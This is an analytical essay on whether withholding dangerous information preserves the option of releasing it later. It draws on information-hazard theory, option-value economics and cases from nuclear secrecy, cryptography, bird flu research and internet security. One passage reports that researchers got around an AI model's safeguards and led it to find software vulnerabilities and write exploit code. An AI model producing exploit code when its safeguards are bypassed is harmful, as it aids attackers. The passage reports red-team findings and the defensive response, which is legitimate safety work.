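# Can Withheld Information Be Released Later? Irreversible Disclosure and Decisions under Deep Uncertainty

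## The argument from irreversibility and the terms it uses

The argument from irreversibility is about whether to publish information that might be dangerous. Publication cannot be undone, but someone who withholds the information can still publish it later. Many people conclude that anyone unsure about the danger should withhold the information for now. This reasoning is familiar to people who worry about engineered pandemics, and it has since spread to decisions about releasing AI systems.

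Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, stated the argument plainly in a 2018 reply to *Informational Hazards and the Cost-Effectiveness of Open Discussion of Catastrophic Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good). The post proposed keeping dangerous technical details secret but discussing the general outlines of catastrophic risks in public. Lewis thought this too lax, partly because publishing a secret is far easier than making a publication secret again. He added that because disclosure is irreversible, uncertainty about it calls for further caution.

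The remark bears on something the post's author had left out. The post contains a formula for the value of a public statement:

$$V = \Delta I - \Delta I_H$$

Here ΔI is the rise in humanity's chance of survival from better preparation, and ΔI_H is the rise in the chance of catastrophe from what malicious people learn. The rule is to speak if V is positive. But the formula doesn't include time and treats speaking or staying silent as a one-time choice. Someone who stays silent today can still speak tomorrow, so a statement with a slightly positive V might still be worth delaying.

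Another commenter in the thread replied that silence can be irreversible too, "as conditions change". The example was the programming language C, which does not check whether a program is reading past the end of a list. Attackers have exploited that gap for decades. If someone had thought of the attack early on and had persuaded C's designers to make list indexing safer and everyone else to avoid insecure languages, people who want secure software today would not have to deal with so much bad C code. Someone who kept the idea quiet could still have published it ten years later, but by then the code existed. The commenter thought this happens only where a threat starts small and grows as a technology spreads and becomes hard to replace, and could not immediately think of a case in biotechnology.

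### Disclosure, withholding and information hazards

Disclosure means making information available to people whom the holder can no longer limit or choose. Posting a genome to a public database is disclosure, but telling one trusted colleague is not, even though the colleague may later post it. Withholding means not disclosing for now while keeping the option to disclose later. A laboratory that burns its only notebooks is not withholding in this sense, because it has given up that option. The disclosure asymmetry is Lewis's observation that a secret can still be made public, but published information cannot be made secret again.

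Someone who accepts the asymmetry can recommend partial disclosure instead of silence. A partial disclosure is a release that the holder limits by audience, content, form or date, and most of Lewis's practical advice was of this kind. In his field, the people who can act on a given risk are usually few and known, such as particular academics, parts of government and some civil society groups. He advised telling them first, because telling the general public as well adds little benefit and much more danger.

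The danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. The definition excludes rumours and lies, though these can also do harm. Because the term refers to a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts as an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, according to an explanation written for Convergence Analysis, a group concerned with existential risk. The same explanation recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where harm is worth bearing in mind but nobody has a specific reason to expect it; otherwise, the stronger term could be applied to all of biology.

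Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. Data hazards include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can be dangerous without such detail. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, who can work out the rest.

The holder can lock up a file of data, but an idea is harder to guard because it can be passed on in a sentence. Sometimes a demonstration is enough to reveal it. Once a nuclear bomb has gone off, every other would-be builder knows that such a bomb is possible. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to information that is already public causes harm. An adversary has an enormous number of ways to do damage, so pointing out the potent ones saves a lot of searching. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to an idea,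 since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Lewis and the post's author disagreed about the distinction between ideas and data. The author considered technical details dangerous but lists of possible risks mostly useful. Lewis replied that the idea can make up most of the danger, because seeing how someone could misuse a thing in principle may be harder than all the steps that follow.

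### Deep uncertainty

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces ordinary risk. They know roughly how rain works, can look up a forecast that puts the chance at 30 per cent, and know how much they mind getting wet. A nineteen-year-old choosing a profession faces deep uncertainty. She does not know what forces will reshape the profession over forty years, cannot honestly put odds on any of them, and does not know what she will care about at fifty.

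The example follows the definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of how the important factors relate to each other, the probabilities to put into the model, and how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three parts. Because disagreement is enough to meet the definition, a committee can face deep uncertainty even if each of its members feels sure.

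In the forum thread, for example, the post's author reasoned that a layman with access only to Wikipedia will not come up with anything truly powerful that a rogue country's secret service could not produce itself. The author also suggested that the world may already be so full of dangerous information that one more item changes little. Lewis could not fathom how anyone could be confident enough of this to base a strategy on it. He pointed out that many criminals and terrorists are not masterminds and may pick up from others an insight they would never have had themselves. These are different models of who does the harm and how they become able to do it. Someone who cannot choose between the models cannot assign probabilities with much confidence. Even two people who agreed on the model and the probabilities could still disagree about how much open science is worth if it carries a small chance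 of mass death.

Choosing without usable probabilities is a large subject with its own decision rules. The asymmetry appeals to people who face such a choice because it seems to spare them the problem: whatever the odds, withholding the information leaves room to change course.

### What "irreversible" has to mean

Taken literally, every act is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked and can't get that afternoon back. A five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska is irreversible in the same way, because the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have. Withholding a research result for a year is also irreversible, because people who could have used it that year did not. If irreversibility meant only that the past can't be changed, it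 would count equally against publishing and withholding.

Sunstein offers two better meanings of irreversibility. The first, from environmental ethics, covers losses that differ in kind from ordinary ones, such as the extinction of a species. Deaths caused by a publication are irreversible in this sense, which is a reason to give them great weight whether or not anyone can recall the publication. The second, from environmental economics, concerns choices. When knowledge is missing but likely to grow, it can be worth accepting some loss now to stay flexible until more is known.

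The disclosure asymmetry depends on the economic meaning of irreversibility. Someone who withholds a secret on Monday can still choose on Tuesday whether to release it, but if she releases it on Monday, she can no longer withhold it on Tuesday.

Economists had been circling this idea for decades. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, made an early attempt at it, and in a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences Koopmans explained what he was after: a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction today "in order to leave open more doors in the future". Such a person might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised machinery would be cheaper if the future pattern of production were already known. Koopmans admitted that his speculations had not gone very far and that the idea was hard to formalise. David Kreps gave it a standard form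 in 1979, by treating people as having preferences over sets of options from which they will choose later. Write V(A) for what it is worth today to be able to choose tomorrow from the set A. Then a larger set is never worse than a smaller set inside it:

$$V(\{\text{release},\ \text{withhold}\}) \ \geq\ V(\{\text{release}\})$$

The sign is "at least", since an extra option that nobody would ever take adds nothing. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, took the next step and related the value of flexibility to how much information the decision maker expects to receive. (What the open choice is worth in the case of a secret takes a calculation of its own.)

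The inequality depends on an unstated assumption that "release" means the same thing on both sides. If releasing on Tuesday does less good than releasing on Monday would have done, the holder who waits gives up the early release in exchange for a choice between a late release and none, so she does not have every option that the holder who releases on Monday has.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects, which are easy to overlook. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait, so keeping options open requires action now. Sunstein therefore associates concern about irreversibility in climate policy with "act, then learn". The C example has the same structure, because insecure code accumulated while the person with the idea did nothing. The similarity is easy to miss because disclosure is itself an irreversible act, and doing nothing seems to keep every option open.

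### The five premises

Lewis offered the asymmetry as one consideration among many and as grounds for further caution. He also thought people should disclose hazardous information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. Others treat the asymmetry as a rule that anyone who is unsure should withhold for now. The argument from the asymmetry to this rule needs five premises.

1. Nobody can undo a release. Reversibility comes in degrees, according to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about this style of reasoning. It depends on how far the effects of an act would fade if left alone, and how far someone could reverse them by trying. So the premise is really that disclosure lies so close to the irreversible end of the scale that the difference hardly matters.

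2. The holder can release withheld information later at little loss. It is not enough that publication remains physically possible. The information must also still do most of the good that it would have done earlier, which was the trouble with a late warning about C.

3. The holder will learn something relevant in the meantime. "Relevant" means that it could change the decision. A holder who knows on Tuesday exactly what she knew on Monday faces Monday's decision a day late. There is another good reason to delay, which is that the release itself may become safer. People who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker first, wait for a fix, and then publish. But they need not be unsure of anything. They know that the flaw is dangerous and are waiting for the world to change. The argument from irreversibility is about people who do not know, and it depends on their finding out.

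4. The holder will still control the choice, and will act on what she learns. Someone else may publish first. Lewis saw some benefit in getting ahead of a more reckless discloser, but thought it usually more important to put off the harm for as long as possible, unless one knows that the other disclosure is imminent. The premise also covers the holder's own conduct. Suppose she learns that the information is safe and leaves it in the drawer anyway, because nobody has the job of reopening the question. Her choice was open the whole time and did no good to anyone.

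5. Waiting costs less than the open choice is worth. An investor, in one of Sunstein's illustrations, might buy land with gold under it that is too expensive to mine today, for the sake of being able to mine if extraction gets cheaper. The purchase makes sense at some prices and not at others. For a withheld result the price is whatever good the information would have done in the meantime. It often mounts gradually, and sometimes it falls due all at once, when a window of opportunity shuts.

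Therefore, when unsure, withhold for now.

The words "for now" limit the conclusion to a single period. A holder who is still unsure next year can run the argument again, but all five premises must also be true of that year. A person can also accept the asymmetry and reject the rule. The commenter who brought up C objected to premise 2, that a later release loses little, without suggesting that a publication could be taken back. The objection applied only to cases in which other people build on a mistake while the person who has noticed it waits.

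## Why released information cannot be recalled, and how far this is true

Suppose a laboratory posts a protocol on its website and regrets it a few hours later. It can delete the page in seconds, but anyone who visited in the meantime may have saved the file and can easily make more copies without telling the laboratory. To get the protocol back, the laboratory would have to find every copy, and it has no list of them. US officials have the same problem when they want to make a released document secret again. Tracing the copies may have been practical in 1982, as the legal scholar Abel argued in *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?* (2015), but once a document is online, nobody can tell how far it has spread.

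Even if the laboratory found every file, the people who had read the protocol would still know its contents, and sometimes one idea is all they need. The American judge Warren (1979) gave an example from the late 1930s in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a ruling on an article about the hydrogen bomb. French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions did not fully account for the further fissions that neutrons from one fission can cause. The point seems elementary now, but for about a year no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight. Anyone who had noticed could have corrected it in a sentence, and nobody could then have made the French team forget the correction.

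Readers also put what they learn into their own papers and products, which circulate separately from the original. Developers who build on a published AI model inherit its flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Deleting the original model does not remove or fix the products already built on it.

An attempt at removal can also draw attention to the information, as the British government found with *Spycatcher*. In the early 1980s the US National Archives asked a researcher to send back some declassified documents, and he did. Officials then classified eleven pages and refused to return them, although they had assured him he would get everything back. Recall is rarely easier than this, because there was one known holder and he cooperated. But Abel recounts that the *Washington Post* ran two unflattering articles about the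 affair, and the government reversed its decision.

### Knowledge, access and harm

"Undoing" a release can mean removing the knowledge from everyone outside the original circle. It can also mean withdrawing access, which stops new people from getting the information but leaves it with those who already have it. Or it can mean cancelling the harm with a defence that makes the knowledge useless to an attacker, even though people still have it.

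Published information can be permanent even when most of the harm it could cause is preventable. Suppose attackers use a newly published software flaw to break into a thousand computers a day, and on day thirty every owner installs a fix. The flaw remains public knowledge, but the break-ins stop at thirty thousand. The owners of those computers do not get their privacy back, and in practice some people never install the fix. The irreversible harm is therefore the damage done before the defence arrives plus any that gets past it afterwards.

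Sometimes the holder can prevent harm from a leak by changing the fact that leaked. Someone who publishes a password by mistake can choose a new one, and a navy can reschedule a convoy whose sailing time has leaked, but this does not work for the genome of a pathogen. Defences against a biological attack include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, which take far longer to put in place than a software update. The *International AI Safety Report* lists both among measures to make societies more resilient to AI-related harm, but says there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work in an AI context.

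### What the holder can still take back

The bare fact that something is possible is the least reversible kind of disclosure, because the holder can take nothing back. But knowing only that it is possible may not help others much in doing it. When Warren ruled in 1979, the world had known for about twenty-six years that hydrogen bombs work, but only five countries had them.

A method is longer, and the holder may be able to collect the copies if only a few people have them. But a competent reader can still reconstruct the important steps from memory. Everything else the method requires may remain under control. Warren doubted that the bomb article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists, but he feared that it would save a medium-sized country from trying some unsuccessful approaches.

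Deletion achieves more with a dataset, because hardly anyone can memorise a long genome or a million records. Once the holder takes the file down, only people who saved a copy still have it. Local court clerks in Virginia put 200 million official records online, of which an estimated 3 per cent, or about six million, contained Social Security numbers. A privacy campaigner, Betty Ostergren, asked officials to take the records down until someone had blacked out the numbers. When they refused, she found records showing politicians' own numbers and posted those on her website. Most counties did black out the numbers in their own files, but that had no effect on her copies. At least one person used her site to commit identity theft.

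Open weights are the numerical parameters of an AI model, published for anyone to download and run. They are too large to memorize, as a dataset is, but unlike a dataset they can be run to perform tasks, even by people who couldn't follow a written method. The *International AI Safety Report* states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

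Cancelling the harm is also harder with open weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can install a fix once for every user, while a developer who has published weights can only offer the fix and hope that people adopt it. Malicious users can also remove the model's safeguards. The developer's best opportunity to prevent this comes before release. Removing harmful material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats the spread of released weights as irreversible and calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, which would help investigators but would not recover the copies.

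Hosted access means using a model on its provider's computers. The provider can still choose who uses the model, so the model itself stays undisclosed in the sense used here, and access can be withdrawn. Anthropic, an American company, had to withdraw access in June 2026. On 9 June it released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown for *Fortune* that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

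According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports, and general access returned the next day. Anthropic says that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government's letter gave no specifics, so it is hard to tell how much danger the shutdown averted.

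The withdrawal stopped ordinary customers from using either model for more than two weeks, but it did not affect what people had already obtained. Any code that Fable 5 had written in its first three days was still on customers' own machines, and the Amazon researchers still knew their technique. The new filter made that technique mostly useless. A provider can also lose the power to withdraw access if someone steals the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warned that security at AI data centres may not be enough to stop the most capable attackers.

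### Making public documents secret again

The US government has tried to recall released information through retroactive classification, which means declaring a document secret after releasing it. President Carter banned the practice in 1978, Reagan allowed it, Clinton banned it again, and George W. Bush and Obama allowed it. Under Obama's order, which was in force when Abel wrote, officials could reclassify a declassified document only if they could reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information". Under the regulations, this meant that officials knew most of the holders and could contact them, and that the information was not about to spread further. For material on a government website, officials also had to consider how many times people had accessed it and whether anyone had copied or publicised it.

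That is a sensible test of whether recall can work. An official defending Reagan's version in 1982 said it was meant for a document that had been released by accident and was held by one person willing to return it. But the test applied only to documents that had once been classified. Officials could classify a document that had never been secret for the first time after publication, without asking whether they could recover it. Agencies also argued that the limits did not apply to documents declassified by mistake, because these had never been properly declassified.

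US agencies have classified documents that were plainly beyond recovery. In 2011 the military put a report on Afghan soldiers' attacks on American colleagues online and then classified it, but the report stayed on the internet. Between 1999 and 2006, agencies removed more than 25,000 documents from the open shelves of the National Archives. A researcher, Matthew Aid, discovered the programme when he noticed that records he had once photocopied were missing. He estimated that at least 40 per cent of the documents the Air Force had classified were already in commercial microfilm collections. The government's own auditors found more than a third of the reclassifications questionable or clearly inappropriate.

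Threats also failed to recover documents that the US Justice Department had released. In 1978 the journalist James Bamford requested the department's files on illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency, and it declassified and released 250 pages. Two years after the agency first objected, the department, now under a new administration, told him that the pages were secret again and that he had to return them. Officials threatened to use the espionage law, but Bamford published the material in a book and nobody prosecuted him.

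Reclassification did change the behaviour of people who follow the rules. In 2000 the auditor of the national missile defence programme made about fifty recommendations for better testing, which appeared in the *Congressional Record*. Four years later, a congressional subcommittee that wanted to follow them up learned that the Pentagon had classified them. Its members could no longer discuss them in open session, and Congress's audit office could not publish a report. Any foreign government could still read the original. Abel concludes that the practice takes a document out of public debate but leaves it available to the country's enemies. Recall therefore serves a holder worried about misuse badly, because it works best on the people who were least likely to do harm.

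### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said everything in it was already public. The government replied that parts of it had never appeared in print, and that public facts could become dangerous when combined. Robert Warren, a federal judge, issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 28 March.

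Warren's main reason was an argument from irreversibility, based on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct his mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war. "Only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible," he wrote. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but thought that slowing them down was very valuable in itself.

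The injunction bound the magazine and the people connected with it, but not others who could work out the same information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry on the case (Parker, 2009). Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, explained the secret in a letter to another senator. The government got an order stopping a Berkeley student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, from printing it. When the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin heard about that order, it printed the letter in a special Sunday edition on 16 September, according to *Sunday September 16, 1979* (1979), a summary of the day's reporting in the *New York Times*.

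The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day. UPI (1979) reported that the department's spokesman said the newspaper had made the issue moot. An injunction against two publications could no longer keep the information secret. The department said it might prosecute those responsible, which would have punished the disclosure without reversing it. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November. By then its legal costs had reached $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

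The lawsuit probably helped the secret to spread. The *Press Connection* acted because of an order against another paper. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own partisan account, describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the supposed secret was not secret. The government also had to confirm some of what it wanted to hide. A foreign weapons designer would have had reason to doubt Morland, a journalist. But to win the injunction, the government submitted a sworn statement from the eminent physicist Hans Bethe that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and Warren quoted it in a public ruling.

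Still, the injunction kept Morland's article out of print for more than six months. It is unclear whether this delayed anybody's weapons programme, since the Argonne letter and Hansen's were circulating before it was lifted. Officials had also declassified two weapons documents by mistake, and these had sat for years in the public section of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled that the mistake had not legally put them in the public domain, but his ruling could not establish who had already read them.

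### Unread, outdated and half-known information

If nobody has read a paper, taking it back restores the secret completely. In 1950 *Scientific American* printed an article on the hydrogen bomb, also by Bethe, and the Atomic Energy Commission objected. The magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had printed and published a changed version. This worked because no copies had gone out. After release, a single reader is enough to make the recall fail, so the holder has to know that there were none. In a Florida case that Abel describes, a sheriff's office left a police report in its press room without removing the name of a rape victim. A trainee reporter picked it up, and the newspaper printed the name. A website's visitor log might show that nobody has opened a file, which would be a good reason to delete it quickly, but the log will not include copies shared elsewhere.

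Information that soon goes out of date is a better counterexample. In 1931 the Supreme Court said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Nobody can make readers forget such a date, and the danger from publishing it is severe, but it is useless to the enemy once the ships have arrived. Warren compared the bomb article to reports of troop movements. The comparison fits the severity of the danger much better than its duration, because the design of a hydrogen bomb does not go out of date. The holder of short-lived information may need to keep it secret for only a few weeks, and an accidental release does harm only until the information goes out of date.

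Partly public information is a harder case. If every part of a secret is already easy to find, republishing it gives up very little that the holder could still have kept secret. But what is easy to find depends on who is looking. Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Millions of readers could have seen the same picture and learned only that the explosion was large. An article that explains the calculation to them discloses something new, which is as hard to recall as any other method. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses a similar measure for open-weight models called "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what is already available. It warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

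Premise 1 is therefore true only in a narrower form. Once people whom the holder cannot identify have a method or a working file, the holder cannot get it back from those determined to keep it, and after an open release it is prudent to assume that such people have it. The premise is false of hosted access, which the holder can withdraw, but true of whatever users have already taken away. Information that cannot be recalled does not necessarily do permanent harm, and someone deciding whether to publish most needs to know whether the harm would be permanent. Publishing a flaw in software that updates itself overnight may do a day's damage, whereas publishing a way to make a virus spread more easily, when there is no vaccine, could leave people exposed for years.

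## Whether withheld information can still be released, and at what loss

The argument from irreversibility also assumes that the holder can publish later at little loss. Suppose a government chemist writes a paper in March, begins to worry about it, and locks it in a safe. The argument requires that she can still publish it next year, that she or whoever has the key by then will actually do so, and that the paper will do as much good then as it would have done in March. It is easy to check that the paper is still in the safe and overlook the other conditions.

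### Five ways a later release can fail

Someone else may publish first. If the paper is harmless, the public still benefits and the chemist loses only the credit. If it is dangerous, the harm happens anyway, and nobody has used the intervening months to prepare a defence.

The secret may leak, and then the chemist can't choose who learns it or when. People who wanted the paper badly enough to steal it may have it long before the people who could protect others from it. Each colleague she consults about whether to publish makes a leak more likely.

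Sometimes the benefit of releasing information depends on when it is released. On 16 June 2020 the researchers running RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, announced that a cheap steroid called dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Their journal article came out a month later. If they had waited until then to announce the result, it would still have been true, but too late to help patients who had died in the meantime for lack of the drug.

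Records go missing, and the people who understand them forget, retire or die. In November 1940 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who was advising the British government, sent the Royal Society four short papers on uranium fission that were too secret to print. "I fear I forgot about them for some months," he wrote in the covering letter. *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (The Register, 2007) reports that the Society found them 66 years late. By then nuclear physicists could learn nothing from them, though they could still interest historians.

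Finally, the institution may never reopen the question. The chemist moves to another job, and her successor does not know why the paper is in the safe. He will get the blame if he releases it and something goes wrong, and nobody will complain if he leaves it there.

### The fission papers, 1940 to 1946

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how American physicists began withholding their work on uranium fission in 1940, before the United States was at war and without a government order. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had tried to organise a pact to withhold such work in 1939, but a French team published anyway. In February 1940 Szilard sent the journal *Physical Review* a paper on nuclear reactors and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. That spring Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a committee to vet fission papers for all the American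 journals. The committee would keep sensitive papers out of print but circulate them to a limited number of researchers.

Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. This credit mattered because a physicist's career depends on being first. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young researchers who were giving up the chance to make a name for themselves.

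The papers held back included two short reports by Glenn Seaborg and colleagues on the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* received in January and March 1941. The journal printed them in April 1946 with their original dates of receipt. The editor had kept the manuscripts on file for those five years, so there was never much doubt that he could release them.

It was not certain that the journal's editor, John Tate, would publish the withheld papers, even though nearly everyone was in favour. According to letters described in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), Tate forwarded 18 withheld items for publication on 5 March 1946, six months after the war ended, and gave Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop him. Condon replied three weeks later. He agreed that more delay would do "actual harm" to research,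 but the "spy scare hysteria" made him nervous and he wanted Tate to check further. Tate then wrote to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman thought that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone but that a prudent man would ask for advice. His reply reached the journal on 8 April, and it is unclear whether Tate asked anybody else before the issue came out.

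For the scientists, the late release was worth almost as much as an early one. Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for the work. Readers gained less, because the Smyth Report, the government's own account of the bomb project, had already discussed plutonium in some detail in August 1945. The release was also incomplete. When physicists met in Chicago and talked openly about fission for the first time since 1940, *Time* magazine noted that the bomb itself was still taboo.

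The physicists probably gained a great deal by waiting. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer material. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the silence also misled allies. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to the rarer material, and the British followed their lead.

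The secrecy itself also revealed information. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that the Americans and British had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and said so in a letter to Stalin. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. That may be too strong, since Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work. The physicists could still release the details in 1946, but Flerov had already learned the most important fact from the absence of papers, which was that the subject was worth pursuing in wartime.

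### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, and delivering it safely was a large part of the work. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a secret paper arguing that they could skip this step. The recipient could give everybody a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis did not know how to make such keys. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related method the next year. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret.

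In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea independently. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially the same method as Cocks. The idea, now called public-key cryptography, protects online payments and much other internet traffic. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The papers had survived, so GCHQ could have released them in any of those 27 years. From 1976 onwards it had little left to protect, because the idea was in a journal anyone could read, but it waited another 21 years. It may have had reasons for not wanting to confirm what it knew. The eventual release settled a question of credit but gave cryptographers no new information they could use.

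The public lost at most the six or seven years between Ellis's paper and the open rediscovery. Computer networks were tiny at the time, so few people would have had a use for the technique. The loss was small only because outsiders published what GCHQ was keeping secret. Bellovin recounts that Ellis once told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did." Academics later found many uses for the new mathematics beyond exchanging keys and signing messages.

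The US National Security Agency tried to suppress academic work on cryptography in the 1960s and 1970s, and later asked researchers to submit their papers for voluntary review. Bellovin thinks the country benefited from the agency's failure. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls, until cryptographic checks ended that kind of attack. If academic researchers had kept their work secret until 1997, as GCHQ did, the country would have gone without such benefits in the meantime.

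### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among mammals. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed as never really settled. Critics feared the altered sequences would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters said health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry.

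In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. One compromise was to give the details only to people who needed them, but Fouchier, in an interview that Bellovin quotes, said his team's list of such people came to well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. He thought a secret shared with more than ten people would soon be "on the street".

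The board changed its advice at the end of March 2012. It had new versions of both papers, and Fouchier's made clearer that the altered virus was less deadly to the laboratory animals than early reports had suggested. Its members had also heard more about the results' value for surveillance, and the government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details with selected experts. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by twelve to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

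The holders released the information about half a year after the original advice. Unlike the papers in the chemist's safe, these had authors who wanted them published, journals ready to publish them, and governments holding meetings about them. The information kept most of its value, since mutations that mattered to surveillance in December still mattered in May. Officials who might have used the details that winter did without them, but no H5N1 pandemic broke out in the meantime. If one had been starting, the same delay could have done great harm. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Whether that year was a loss depends on whether the experiments were worth doing, which the two sides disputed.

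### An internet flaw, 1990 to 1995

Around 1990, Bellovin discovered that an attacker could plant false answers in the domain name system, which translates the names of websites and other computers into numerical addresses. After talking to various people, he decided not to publish, which he thinks was a mistake. He gave his paper to trusted colleagues and to CERT, an organisation that coordinates responses to computer attacks, and they passed it on to others.

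Somebody eventually used the attack in earnest, and Bellovin published the paper in 1995. He does not know whether a colleague was careless with the paper, a hacker stole it, or the attackers found the weakness themselves. He later thought the delay had mainly held up work on defences.

He was still able to publish the paper after five years, but it was less useful by then. The internet had grown from a few hundred thousand computers to several million, and nearly all of them relied on a system with a weakness most of their owners had never heard of. Changing the design after 1995 meant persuading companies and governments all over the world, rather than the fairly small community of engineers whose agreement would have been enough in 1990. Many domain names still lacked the cryptographic protection decades later.

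This is one man's judgement of his own decision, and he cannot know what attackers would have done with the paper in 1990. They might have caused a lot of damage before anyone had a fix. But a late release is worth least when people keep building on the mistake in the meantime, as they did here every day that he waited.

### How rarely institutions reopen the question

Bellovin published when he saw the attack, and Tate wrote to Condon because he wanted the papers in print. Large institutions often have nobody who pushes for release in this way. The United States has good figures on this because its Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor may not disclose or patent the invention. The law requires officials to renew each order every year in peacetime, so in principle somebody regularly reconsiders every secret.

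Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's own numbers:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 |
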